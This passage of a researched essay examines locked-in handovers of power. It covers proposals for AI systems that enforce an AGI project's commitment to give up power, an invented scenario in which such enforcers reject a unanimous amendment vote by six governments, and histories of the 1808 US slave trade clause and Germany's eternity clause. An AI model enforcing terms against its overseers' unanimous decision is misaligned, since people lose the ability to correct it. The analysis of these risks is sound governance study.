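# How a locked-in handover of power can go wrong: obsolete conditions, unready recipients and no way to amend

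## What a locked-in handover is and how its terms can be wrong

A handover of power is the transfer of authority from a temporary holder to someone else, as when an occupying army returns a country to its own government or a company's founders pass control to trustees. The holder has promised beforehand to give up the power, and the recipient has to rely on that promise and whatever backs it. A locked-in handover has terms so hard to change that they will very probably persist. Lawyers have long tried to achieve this with clauses that no ordinary majority can alter. Some researchers now think that AI systems could lock in terms far more thoroughly, by enforcing them against everyone, including the holder.

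The idea matters most for proposals about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people can do, though definitions vary. Some of these proposals would let one project hold exceptional power through a dangerous period and then pass it on. Enforcement by AI could make the handover credible, but it would also make a mistake in the terms very hard to undo, and the drafters would be writing for conditions they had not yet seen.

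### Why let one project hold power at all

Several companies are competing to build AGI. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) wrote that they wish, or claim to wish, to go slower and spend more on safety, but would lose their position to the others if they did. A single international project would have no such rivals, so its members could decide how to balance development and safety research. Finke doubted that many governments would pursue the idea, since the project could become powerful compared with any one member state.

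The philosopher William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, made a similar comparison in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*. He wrote that an international project is more likely than regulated private companies to have a monopoly on AGI development, which could reduce racing and leave more time to manage misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. The same note, published as Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), has a draft treaty in its appendix. His support is tentative, and in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* he names concentration of power among his main hesitations.

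One response to that worry is to make the project temporary. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* starts from the possibility that the first project to develop AGI grows into a world government. It tentatively suggests running the project under an "explicitly interim and time-bound" arrangement, with definitive governance to follow. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that centralising is probably net bad because it concentrates power, but calls this very uncertain. Part of the disagreement depends on whether a project could bind itself to give up power. If it could, the objection about concentrated power would be weaker, though the project might still abuse its position before then.

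### Why a promise to let go is weak

Even if a project's leaders sincerely promise to give up power, the promise may reassure nobody. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives two reasons. The paper considers a promise by the United States not to use an overwhelming AI advantage to threaten the survival of rival states, but both reasons apply to any holder of power who grows stronger while the promise is in force.

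Two problems could undermine a promise to hand over power. The first, called the power shift problem, is that a penalty that deters the holder today may not deter it once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. A sum of money that looks enormous now could look trivial after an AI-driven boom. States usually punish broken promises in later dealings, but a holder that has outgrown the international system may not care how others treat it. The second, called the type shift problem, is that the people in charge may change. Officials leave, successors arrive, and those who stay may change their minds as dominance comes within reach. Even a sincere leader's promise gives little evidence about what the person in charge ten years later will decide.

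Gestures of good faith have the same problem. A project could spend heavily to signal that it means to give up power, but one that secretly meant to keep it would spend as much, because it has more to gain from being trusted. A project could also place assets in escrow with a third party, who would keep them if the project broke its word, but someone has to decide when the assets go back. Patell and Guest point out that if they go back on a fixed date, the project can wait, collect them and then break its promise. It might even be strong enough to seize them. Patell and Guest don't conclude that promises are hopeless. Rivals may doubt that a decisive AI advantage is possible, or that the United States would abuse it, and in that case several modest measures together might satisfy them. A temporary AI project leaves rivals less room for such doubts, because it exists to hold that power.

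### What a handover has to specify

An enforceable handover needs four written terms. The trigger is the date, event or finding that starts the handover. The recipient is the person, body or population that is to receive the power. The third term specifies what passes to the recipient, and the fourth, the amendment path, is the procedure for lawfully changing the terms.

Of these terms, the trigger has received the closest study. Finke examined a related question, when to relax an international limit on the computing power used to train AI, and graded the possible conditions. A fixed time limit scored high on verifiability because anyone can check the date, but low on accuracy because the date gives no information about the danger. Progress in preparedness, by which he meant safety research and society's ability to absorb the effects of AI, scored high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability.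 Interested parties would also try to manipulate whatever condition the drafters chose. Companies would work to satisfy it regardless of its purpose, and an opponent of relaxation could stage AI incidents to keep the limit in force. Precedent offers little help, since none of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed has specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. He recommended deferring the choice of conditions. The limits would run for five years, with an option to extend them by two, while a new organisation proposed conditions and the signatories tried to agree on them.

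The terms of a handover can easily be too narrow, covering only the models, the data centres and the legal authority over them. Patell and Guest observed that technologies invented with the help of powerful AI could give their owner a decisive advantage without the AI itself. A project that hands over its models but keeps the weapons it designed with them has kept much of its power.

Terms like these can be wrong in three main ways. The conditions can become obsolete, so that the trigger still works as written but no longer marks the moment the drafters had in mind. The recipient can be unready, without the staff, money or legitimacy to use the power, or captured, meaning controlled by an interest it ought to be independent of. And there may be no lawful way to amend the terms once people notice the problem. The lack of a way to amend does the most harm, because it leaves the parties unable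 to repair the other failures.

Under ordinary law, a treaty without an amendment clause doesn't trap its signatories. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quoted, allows states to end a treaty at any time if all the parties consent. In narrow cases, a state may also invoke an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for leaving. An AI system that enforces a treaty would apply these rules only if its makers had included them.

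Conditions could also go out of date much faster than drafters are used to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress within a decade, while human deliberation and institutional calendars stayed at roughly their old speed. It illustrates the pace by imagining the last hundred years compressed into ten. Thirty newly independent states would write their constitutions within a single year, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. At that rate, a handover date set five years ahead would come after as much technical change as fifty years used to bring.

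### How AI systems could enforce the terms

The fullest account of the mechanism is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argued that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that faithfully pursue any of a wide variety of goals for millions of years. Their examples include a ban on certain weapons and a rule that keeps future decisions democratic, so a handover is a modest case by comparison. They also suggested that groups willing to compromise could settle disputes by jointly designing AI systems around the compromise and giving those systems the means, including military means, to uphold it. This could solve the commitment problem that makes a bare promise unreliable.

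Locking in the terms of a handover starts with storing them. Writing preserves only part of what its writers thought, and nobody can now ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma they never faced. An AI system could instead work through edge cases at length with the people who agree the terms, until it understands in detail what they mean and why. Engineers would then keep many digital copies of that system, and computers could compare the copies and correct any that differ from the majority. The chance that random damage corrupts most of the copies falls exponentially as copies are added. If the copies are kept far apart, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy the terms.

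AI systems then have to act on what they have stored. Past regimes depended on soldiers and officials with wishes of their own, and some fell when those people stopped obeying. AI systems that share the institution's goal would take over these jobs. In a handover, the systems guarding the models and running the data centres would carry out the transfer when the trigger arrived, whatever the project's leaders wanted by then.

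But acting in the world requires learning, which might shift the systems' goals. Finnveden and his co-authors proposed that for unclear or high-stakes cases the institution should start up a fresh copy of the original system, which has had no chance to drift and needs to learn only the facts that bear on the case. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill compared this to Americans conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, two framers of the US Constitution, and treating their answers as decisive, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret the text as it does today.

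The way someone briefs a fresh copy can still sway its judgment. The institution would therefore start many copies, give each a different summary of the evidence with the arguments in a different order, let them discuss the case, and take a majority vote. The vote would remove drift that is effectively random, but not an error that all the copies share, such as a badly chosen trigger in the original terms.

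These claims are about what people could one day build, and *AGI and Lock-in* does not forecast that anyone will. It assumes that AGI exists and that someone has learned to align it. Its authors considered the argument about storage solid, along with the argument that an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could resist disruption. They were less sure that goals would stay fixed and said they could not rule out every source of drift. They thought lock-in requires solving only a simpler version of the alignment problem, since human-level systems would suffice and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods.

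Patell and Guest were more cautious about present techniques. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably refuse certain requests, and outsiders would struggle to verify that a system does so. AI systems also help to build their successors, so a guarantee would have to survive from each generation to the next. If engineers solved these problems, Patell and Guest warned, others could use the same technology to lock in poorly chosen or malicious principles.

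### A lock that people can still open

Enforcement of this kind can leave room for change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how an institution could be "stable in the face of everything but" certain people's decisions. They thought it plausibly good for an institution to change only through a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. An AI system could thus block a holder who tries to stay in office and still obey a vote of the population due to receive the power.

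A locked-in handover can include a procedure for amending its terms, and can even protect that procedure from the holder. If it has none, its drafters left it out, perhaps because the holder could try to take over any such procedure. Each handover has to strike some balance between rigidity and flexibility.

Drafters might hope to avoid that choice by storing the purpose of the terms along with the text. An AI system that knew why they had picked a certain date could notice that the reason no longer applied. But then someone has to tell sensible reinterpretation from drift, and *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that where the line falls depends on the goal. It also describes how an institution that feared drift above all might handle a case its systems could not resolve. The institution could pick an option that was poor but not catastrophic, and keep the troublesome argument away from its systems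 in future. In a handover, the option that looks cautious will often be to leave power where it is.

### Mistaken commitments

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses similar worries about AI agents in general under the heading "rigidity and mistaken commitments". It defines making a commitment as binding oneself so that backing out is impossible or costly. Delegating enforcement to AI agents effectively removes people from the loop. The commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives the parties a reason to remove the people who could catch a mistake.

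Hammond and colleagues' main illustration is Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union built to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. After activation there would have been little chance to override it. They also cite a 2003 accident in which an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane during the Iraq war, killing both people aboard. The operators had one minute to override the system and chose to trust it. An amendment path may therefore be worth little if people lack the time and confidence to use it. As remedies, Hammond and colleagues suggest keeping humans involved in high-stakes settings and developing AI agents that can renegotiate commitments fairly when circumstances change.

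Stronger enforcement does not settle whether the terms should be enforced. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on commitments that AI agents cannot break, presents a method for enforcing agreed requirements but notes that deciding which agreements to permit "requires a broader institutional account". It also suggests a practice that the drafters of a handover could adopt. Before signing, the parties record every premise that remains an assumption, who accepts responsibility for it, and what they will do if it fails.

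Cullen O'Keefe described the underlying difficulty early on, in a 2019 technical report for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He was writing about agreements made before advanced AI arrives that are meant to shape the world afterwards, and he distinguished three kinds of ignorance. Under uncertainty, the parties can list the possible futures but don't know which one will come. Under indeterminacy, they can't list them all. Under unfamiliarity, the future may be very strange to them.

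If the parties face only uncertainty, and the list of possible futures is short, they can write a rule for each. That method fails under indeterminacy or unfamiliarity, however careful the drafting. O'Keefe concluded that parties who want a stable agreement may have to accept that some binding decisions will be made later, when people know more, and set standards now to constrain those decisions. Contract law already has tools for this, such as renegotiation and third-party rulings. He granted that a powerful party could exploit this flexibility, and that the danger would sometimes be too great to justify it.

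### An invented example

Suppose six governments set up a joint AGI project and sign this article: "On the first 1 January after the project's AI systems pass the safety tests in Annex A, the project shall transfer its models and data centres to the Council described in Annex B. No party may amend this article or its annexes." Aligned AI systems guard the models and enforce the article.

The tests in Annex A date from the year of signature and require human examiners to read a system's written reasoning. Five years later the project's best systems no longer reason in text, so none of them can pass, though they easily pass newer, stricter tests. The condition is obsolete, and the project stays in power. Three years after that, the project's director decides an early January handover would suit him. He takes an old model out of storage and submits it to the examiners, and it passes.

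The Council has nine employees, none of them an engineer, and has met twice. Because it is not ready to run the data centres itself, it hires the company that ran them for the project. Within months the company has captured the Council, and the company's managers are writing the Council's decisions.

All six governments had foreseen this. A year before the transfer, they voted unanimously to replace the tests and to postpone the handover until the Council had a proper staff. The enforcing systems treated the vote as a hard case and started a thousand fresh copies of the original, giving each the evidence in a different order. The copies agreed, correctly, that the article allows no amendment, so the transfer went ahead on the terms the governments had signed.

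## The US Constitution's protection of the slave trade until 1808

In 1787 the drafters of the US Constitution wrote a clause that barred Congress from banning the importation of enslaved people from abroad until 1808. Nobody could lawfully amend the clause before then, even if every state agreed. In effect, the states held a power, Congress was its recipient, and the date triggered the handover. Congress kept to the arrangement to the day, although no machine enforced it.

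### What the clause locked

Article I, section 9, clause 1 barred Congress from prohibiting the "Migration or Importation of such Persons as any of the States now existing shall ..." before 1808, though Congress could tax importation at up to ten dollars a person. The drafters avoided the word "slaves". Article V, which sets out how to amend the Constitution, provided that no amendment made before 1808 "shall in any Manner affect" the clause. It gave the same protection to a clause on direct taxes.

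The clause only stopped Congress from banning the importation of slaves into states that existed when the Constitution was written. Each of those states could still ban imports itself. The words "now existing" excluded territories and future states. Congress could also act against Americans who carried slaves from Africa to foreign countries, because those voyages brought nobody into a state.

The clause only barred Congress from banning the slave trade before 1808. The National Constitution Center points out that it grants no power to restrict the trade, and that Congress presumably relied on its general powers over commerce when it passed a ban. If no majority had wanted one by then, the trade would have continued.

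### How 1800 became 1808

The first draft of the clause had no end date. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Debates in the Philadelphia Convention Over the Foreign Slave Trade* (2025) traces the clause through the notes of James Madison, a Virginia delegate who kept the fullest record of the convention. On 6 August a committee proposed that Congress should never be able to tax or prohibit the importation of slaves. Two days later, Rufus King of Massachusetts said he had hoped for at least a time limit.

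John Rutledge of South Carolina told the critics that religion and humanity had nothing to do with it, and that the true question was whether the southern states would join the Union. His colleague Charles Cotesworth Pinckney said he would treat rejection of the clause as the exclusion of South Carolina from the Union. Other delegates doubted that these states would stay out. Some southerners had suggested that their states would soon stop importing slaves on their own, and James Wilson of Pennsylvania replied that states that intended to stop would never stay out of the Union over a possible ban. Pinckney then admitted that he did not expect South Carolina to stop "in any short time".

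A new committee proposed a compromise on 24 August that prevented a federal ban only until 1800. The next day Pinckney moved to change 1800 to 1808, and Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts seconded him. Madison's notes record no argument for the later year, only his own objection that twenty years was long enough for the trade to do all the harm anyone feared from it, and that so long a term would be "more dishonorable to the National character than to say nothing about it". The motion passed by seven states to four. New Hampshire, Massachusetts and Connecticut voted with Maryland and the three southernmost states, against New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Virginia.

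Madison may have made his own part in the debate look better. The Quill Project's *Madison Against Slavery* reports the historian Mary Sarah Bilder's suggestion that after the convention, probably in 1789, he changed or added the antislavery remarks recorded for late August. The convention's change of the date is not in doubt.

On 10 September, at Rutledge's demand, the delegates voted nine states to one, with one divided, to add the bar on amendment. Rutledge said he could never agree to a power by which states "not interested in that property and prejudiced against it" might alter the articles on slavery. He had reason to worry, because the Carolinas and Georgia could not have blocked an amendment by themselves. Article V requires three quarters of the states to ratify an amendment, which then meant ten of thirteen.

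George Mason of Virginia refused to sign the Constitution, and Liberty Fund (2022) quotes his complaint that it tied the legislature's hands on the slave trade for "twenty odd Years". Madison defended the clause in *Federalist, no. 42*. He wished the power to ban the trade had taken effect at once, but called the time limit "a great point gained in favor of humanity". Wilson also defended it in *James Wilson in the Pennsylvania Convention*, telling the delegates deciding whether his state should ratify that it was "all that could be obtained".

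### What Congress could still do

Petitioners asked Congress to end the slave trade as early as 1790. It replied by declaring its powers, which included stopping Americans from supplying foreigners with slaves. The historian Andy Cabot recounts in *Why may not our country be enriched by that lucrative traffic?* that abolition societies then turned to the foreign trade because Congress could not ban imports. In 1794 Congress outlawed fitting out ships for the foreign trade, with almost no opposition. The act, reproduced in DocsTeach's *An Act to prohibit the carrying on the slave trade*, imposed the loss of the ship, a $2,000 penalty for anyone who helped to prepare it and $200 for each person carried. Wood (2022) calls such victories incomplete but says they would have been impossible under the Articles of Confederation, the weaker charter that the Constitution replaced.

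Congress went further in 1800 and barred Americans from investing in foreign slave ships or working on them. In 1803, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Primary Sources*, it added fines for bringing newly imported slaves into states that prohibited the trade. The fines were consistent with the clause, which protected only imports that a state was willing to admit.

These laws were hard to enforce. After the government condemned the *Lucy*, a ship belonging to a powerful Rhode Island slaving family, a customs collector sent his deputy to the auction to stop the family buying it back cheaply. The family's accomplices kidnapped the deputy, and the family recovered the ship. American slaving voyages to Cuba doubled between the 1794 act and the 1800 act. Cabot also used the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade Database, which compiles records of individual voyages, and found that the whole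 American traffic rose 71% from 1787–1793 to 1794–1800. He gives even larger rises for both its domestic and foreign branches, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The navy made some difference once Congress let it seize slavers on their way to Africa. After it captured three ships in 1800, the American carrying trade fell 54% the following year, but the navy soon shrank and the trade recovered.

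The clause also had effects beyond its text. In a Massachusetts case over the sale of 94 people in Cuba, the defence successfully argued that the clause had nullified the state's own law against the slave trade, although its wording restrains only Congress.

Even so, the states closed their ports to the trade on their own. South Carolina did so in 1792, North Carolina in 1794 and Georgia, the last importing state, in 1798. For about five years, no state used its right under the clause to allow imports. The Virginia jurist St. George Tucker wrote in *Blackstone's Commentaries* in 1803 that Congress would probably never need to use its power to ban the trade.

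### South Carolina reopens the trade

In December of that year the South Carolina legislature voted to reopen the slave trade. Cabot, drawing on the work of the historian James McMillin, writes that slave traders brought 67,000 people to the state between 1804 and 1807, about a fifth of all the people they ever delivered to North American markets. Nearly 33,000 of them arrived at Charleston in the last legal year.

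Other counts also show a very large trade within a few years, but their totals differ, partly because they cover different places and periods. The Equal Justice Initiative says more than 40,000 people passed through Charleston between 1803 and 1807. The encyclopedia article *Slave Trade, African* gives a figure of over 55,000 arrivals in the whole country in the same period. Concannon Smith, in *The Black Vomit in Charleston*, puts the total after the reopening at about 75,000. The University of Wisconsin–Madison gives a figure of about 100,000 for Georgia and South Carolina together between 1800 and 1808.

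The approaching deadline was one cause. McMillin told Charleston City Paper, for *Get as many slaves as you can*, that people "knew this was their last shot at importing Africans". But the United States had also agreed to buy the Louisiana territory from France a few months before the vote, and *The Louisiana purchase and South Carolina's reopening of the slave trade* (Shugerman, 2002) argues that the purchase drove the reversal. Cabot describes planters who wanted labour for new cotton plantations, and Charleston merchants who hoped to sell slaves to Louisiana. The two accounts are compatible if Louisiana and cotton explain why the state reopened the trade, and the deadline helps to explain why about half of the arrivals came in the final year.

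The clause did not cover Louisiana, so Congress had full authority there. In 1804 it banned the foreign slave trade in the territory and restricted the entry of slaves from the existing states. A year later, under pressure from local planters and worried about secession, it let slaveholders bring in slaves from anywhere in the United States. Because the clause still protected the foreign trade in the original states, traders could now land Africans legally in Charleston and ship them along the coast to Louisiana, which undermined Congress's ban there. About 2,000 people reached the territory around New Orleans that way, close to 30% of all the slaves brought there in the four years before the 1808 federal ban.

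Congress could still tax the trade, but only up to ten dollars a head. David Bard of Pennsylvania proposed the full amount soon after South Carolina reopened the trade, and southern members defeated the proposal with help from parts of New England. Other proposals failed over the next year and a half. Even if one had passed, ten dollars might have done little. A high enough tax can work as a ban. According to the Charleston County Public Library, a 1764 South Carolina tax law kept any new Africans from legally arriving at Charleston between November 1765 and February 1769. The cap prevented Congress from setting a tax that high. Roger Sherman of Connecticut had remarked in 1787 that the smallness of the duty showed its purpose was revenue.

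### The first permitted day

In December 1806 President Thomas Jefferson congratulated Congress on the approach of the time when it could act "constitutionally" against the slave trade. The Constitution forbade a ban from taking effect before 1808, but it did not stop Congress from passing one earlier with a later starting date. Jefferson signed the ban on 2 March 1807, and it applied from 1 January 1808, so slave ships kept arriving during the ten months in between.

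The act set heavier penalties than the law of 1794, including a forfeit of $20,000, according to the text in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Act Prohibiting Importation of Slaves*. Southern members had weakened the bill before it passed, however. Peter Early of Georgia opposed the death penalty for traders because, he said, southerners did not consider slavery a crime.

The act ended the large, open trade, but smuggling continued on a smaller scale. In 1810 President Madison told Congress that traders were evading the law by bringing slaves in through neighbouring ports and territories. Historians have no reliable count of how many people were smuggled in. Schlager Group's *Act to Prohibit the Importation of Slaves* puts illegal imports up to 1861 at less than a fifth of the 40,000 it gives for the eight years before the ban, though that 40,000 is far below Cabot's count for South Carolina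 alone. America's Best History, a popular site that does not show its evidence, gives 50,000 to 250,000 over fifty years. Even the top of that range averages 5,000 a year, compared with nearly 33,000 at Charleston in the last legal year.

It did not touch the buying and selling of slaves inside the country. The clause set an exact date but left unclear whether Congress then gained power over that trade too. The answer depended on the word "migration". If the word meant movement between states, the bar that lapsed in 1808 had covered the internal trade as well, and Congress could now regulate it. Southerners held that the clause covered only importation from abroad. *The Constitution and the Migration of Slaves*, a law review article on the dispute, notes that Madison supported the southern reading and that Joseph Story, an influential commentator on the Constitution, adopted it. Wilson had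 promised much more in Pennsylvania, where he considered the clause "as laying the foundation for banishing slavery out of this country", a passage quoted in Constituting America's *Article I, Section 9, Clause 1 of the United States Constitution*.

### Was the date worth its price?

The best evidence in favor of setting a date is that the transfer caused little trouble. Congress gained the power to ban the trade without a second constitutional fight, because the clause protecting the trade and the ban on amending that clause expired together. Under the draft of 6 August, opponents of the trade would have needed an amendment, which the slaveholding states could have together blocked.

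By 1807, though, Congress was ready to use the power. It had been legislating for eighteen years, and it had customs officers, courts, some experience of laws against the slave trade, and a majority that wanted the power. Some slaveholders also stood to gain from a ban. Pinckney had said in 1787 that if imports stopped, Virginia's slaves would "rise in value". A recipient without staff or a majority could have reached the same date and left the power unused.

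Defenders of the bargain also have to assume that the southern threat to stay out of the Union was real. Rutledge and Pinckney insisted that it was. John Dickinson of Delaware could not believe it, particularly as Congress was unlikely to use its power over the trade immediately. Nobody can now check who was right. In the conclusion of his 1896 history of the trade's suppression, W. E. B. Du Bois blamed "a fatal spirit of temporizing" that took hold when abolition seemed possible. Bentley University's *The Conclusion of the Suppression* reproduces the passage.

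The case against the bargain is strongest for the eight years that Pinckney added. All 67,000 arrivals in Cabot's count came after 1800. If the committee's date had stood, Congress could have banned imports while no state allowed them, and South Carolina's legislators could not then have reopened the trade. Congress might not have done so, but in 1800 it passed the tougher law on foreign voyages by a wide majority. The wrong date therefore did very great harm to people who had no part in choosing it.

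It's harder to blame the deadline itself for the rush. Cotton and Louisiana would have drawn slave ships to Charleston without it. Because traders knew exactly how long they had, the deadline probably brought forward some purchases that planters would otherwise have spread over later years, and the same incentive could produce a race before an AI agreement expires. But the deadline also stopped the legal trade, and without it the ships would have kept coming after 1807.

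The clause itself stopped Congress from limiting the trade by ordinary law in 1803, when both Jefferson's party and its opponents included people willing to vote for limits. The Article V proviso, which barred amending the clause before 1808, probably mattered less, although it removed any reason to attempt an amendment. An amendment needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, and after 1803 Congress could not find a simple majority even for a ten-dollar tax on each imported slave.

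### Guarantees with no date

The delegates added a second proviso to Article V, with no end date, protecting each state's right to the same number of Senate votes whatever its population. On 15 September, two days before the signing, Sherman said he feared that three quarters of the states might abolish particular states or take away their equality in the Senate. He asked for a guarantee against both, and for another protecting each state's internal affairs. According to *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*, Madison replied, "Begin with these special provisos, and every State will insist on them". Sherman lost by eight states to three. He then moved to strike out the whole amendment article, and lost again.

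Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania proposed a shorter version, that no state should lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. The convention accepted it without debate, in response to what Madison called "the circulating murmurs of the small States". The guarantee is still in force, although the states' populations now differ much more than they did then. It can in a sense be amended, since a state may consent to lose its equal vote, but this requires the agreement of the states that would lose by it. The slave trade clause, by contrast, expired in 1808 without needing South Carolina's consent.

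As Southern states left the Union in 1861, Congress looked for ways to keep them and came close to adding a far worse, permanent guarantee to the Constitution. Representative Thomas Corwin of Ohio proposed that "No amendment shall be made to the Constitution" that would let Congress abolish slavery in any state or interfere with it, according to the National Archives' *Unratified Amendments*. The House passed the text by 133 votes to 65 and the Senate by 24 to 12, according to Ohio Civil War Central's *Corwin Amendment*. Eleven Southern states had left before enough states could ratify it.

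Unlike the slave trade clause, the Corwin Amendment set no date after which Congress could act. Germany later used a permanent bar on amendment for the opposite purpose, to protect human dignity. Four years after the vote on Corwin's text, the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery throughout the country. Corwin's text would have made that unlawful, at least as a single step. It did not expressly forbid its own repeal, so abolitionists might have repealed it first and then abolished slavery. A court could have accepted that route or rejected it as a trick. An AI system enforcing the clause would have needed instructions on whether to allow it.

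Ohio ratified Corwin's amendment in May 1861 and withdrew its approval in 1864. Congress set no deadline for ratification, so the amendment is technically still pending, according to Constituting America's *A Look Back in History*. A Texas legislator introduced a resolution to ratify it in 1963.

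## Germany's eternity clause and the Allied return of power to West Germany

The Corwin Amendment's permanent guarantee never came into force, but the one German politicians wrote into West Germany's 1949 constitution did. It bars amendments to a few principles and still applies. In the month the constitution was adopted, the United States, Britain and France, which occupied the western part of the country, published a list of the powers they would keep for the time being and promised to review it within eighteen months. They returned these powers in stages, ending in 1990.

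### The principles nobody may amend

The drafters called their text the Basic Law. Kommers explains in *The Basic Law* that they chose the modest name to stress that the text was provisional, and kept the word "constitution" for when Germany as a whole could decide its own future.

Parliament can amend most of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, with a two-thirds majority in both houses. Article 79(3), which German lawyers call the eternity clause, forbids some amendments whatever the majority. Parliament may not abolish the division of the country into states (Länder), end the states' part in making federal law, or change the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable and obliges the state to protect it. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state in which all public authority comes from the people. It also binds parliament to the constitution,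 and officials and courts to the law.

The drafters of the eternity clause had the Enabling Act in mind. In March 1933 this act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The government got the two-thirds majority required for an amendment after arresting Communist members and posting stormtroopers at the vote. Because the old constitution set no limit on what an amendment could change, the Nazis could claim that they had taken power legally. The act was due to expire on 1 April 1937, but by then Hitler controlled parliament, which renewed it.

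The eternity clause could not stop a party that was willing to break the law, but it could keep that party from using a constitutional amendment to make a dictatorship look legal. West Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, understood the clause this way in 1970, according to Scholtes (2025) in *Freeing Constitutional Identity from Unamendability*.

Article 79(3) sets no date, names no recipient and leaves the detailed form of institutions open. Parliament may change the voting system or the chancellor's powers, and states can merge, as three in the south-west did in 1952. By 1993 parliament had amended the Basic Law 39 times. The Federal Constitutional Court must use judgment to decide whether an amendment affects human dignity, whereas the US Constitution's bar on certain amendments before 1808 depended only on the date.

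### Secret wiretaps, 1970

The court's first big test arose from the occupation. After most of their powers had ended, the Allies kept the right to monitor post and telephones in West Germany to protect their troops. They had agreed that this right would lapse once German authorities had similar powers under German law. The government therefore prepared a surveillance law, and in June 1968 parliament amended Article 10, which protects the privacy of letters and telephone calls. Where surveillance served to protect the state or its democratic order, the law could now provide that the person being monitored would never be told, and could replace court review with review by a body chosen by parliament.

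The government of the state of Hesse and several judges and lawyers from Mannheim challenged the amendment, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Wiretapping Judgment* (1970). Hesse argued that the amendment violated human dignity, the separation of powers and the right to complete legal protection.

The court rejected the challenge by five votes to three. According to Gözler's *Judicial Review of Constitutional Amendments*, the majority thought a body appointed by parliament gave enough protection against unlawful surveillance. They also held that courts should interpret Article 79(3) narrowly, because it is an exception to the general rule that parliament may amend the constitution. In their view, parliament could modify even a basic principle from within the system, as long as it did not abandon the principle altogether.

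The majority did, however, strike down a provision of the surveillance law that barred officials from telling people about the surveillance afterwards, even when telling them could do no harm. The European Court of Human Rights noted this in *Klass and Others v. Germany*, a later complaint from some of the same people, and accepted the rest of the scheme in 1978.

Three judges thought the amendment itself was void. In their *Dissenting Opinion*, Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970) objected that their colleagues had saved it by choosing an interpretation that fit the constitution, as courts often do with doubtful laws. They argued that the amendment's wording was clear, that it contained no duty of later notification, and that it allowed officials to keep people uninformed permanently. They concluded that a text with this meaning could not stand under Article 79(3).

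According to the German weekly Jungle World, these were the first judges to use a new right to publish dissents. One of them, Fabian von Schlabrendorff, was among the few survivors of the plot to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944. The clause was only 21 years old, and judges who had lived under the dictatorship it was written against disagreed about how much it prohibited. If it forbids only the outright abandonment of a principle, parliament could weaken that principle through a series of small, lawful amendments, but if it forbids any serious weakening, judges will decide many questions that voters would otherwise settle.

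### Microphones in private homes, 2004

In March 1998 parliament amended Article 13, which protects the home, to let police use hidden microphones in private homes when investigating serious crimes. Three politicians from the FDP, a small liberal party, complained to the court. DW's *German Eavesdropping Law Unconstitutional* (2004) reports that their party had been in the government that passed the measure.

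The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004* (2004) again upheld the amendment, but held that human dignity includes a core of private life with absolute protection. Police may not intrude on that core, and no court may weigh it against the need to solve a crime. The judges gave parliament until June 2005 to correct the law implementing the amendment.

The amendment contains no exception for the core of private life. The judges took that limit from Article 1 and applied it to Article 13. Two of them, Renate Jaeger and Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt, opposed the amendment itself, much as the dissenters had in 1970. Narrow interpretation had an obvious attraction for the majority because it prevents an amendment's most troubling uses but leaves parliament's text in place. Annulment would have meant overruling two thirds of both houses. Gözler discusses five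 cases in which the court tested the content of amendments against the eternity clause, and the court rejected every challenge to the amendments themselves.

### The Lisbon Treaty, 2009

In 2009 the main target was the Treaty of Lisbon, which reorganised the European Union and gave it more power. German politicians and citizens argued that it would leave their parliament with too little to decide. If they were right, voting in German elections would lose much of its point.

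In its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009), the Federal Constitutional Court let Germany ratify the treaty on the condition that parliament first fix an accompanying German law. The court found that this law gave parliament too small a say in later transfers of power. Parliament fixed it within three months.

The court's reasoning went much further than its result. The judges held that parliament cannot use a transfer of powers to the European Union to do what it cannot do by amending the constitution. They also held that the Basic Law guarantees Germany's existence as a sovereign state, although neither Article 1 nor Article 20 mentions sovereignty. Joining a European federal state would transfer sovereignty irrevocably, so Germany's representatives may not take that step. Only the German people could approve it, by deciding directly. Other transfers must remain revocable in principle, and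 Germany must stay free to leave the Union. The court thus derived limits on transferring power from a ban on certain constitutional amendments.

Schönberger (2009) wrote in *Lisbon in Karlsruhe* that probably no other judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had an argument so much at odds with its result as the Lisbon judgment. Scholtes finds "little rhyme or reason" in the judges' list of tasks at the core of national democracy, which includes criminal law, taxation, welfare and culture.

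The court had also changed its mind about what the clause covers, although the text it was interpreting had stayed the same. By Gözler's account, the majority in 1970 held that the clause did not protect the rule of law as such, because neither Article 1 nor Article 20 names it. In 2009 the judges listed the rule of law among the principles that no amendment may affect. Scholtes points to a 1974 judgment in which the court said that European law could not change the constitution's basic structure "without a constitutional amendment", which suggests that an amendment could have done so.

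### Whether the people could start again

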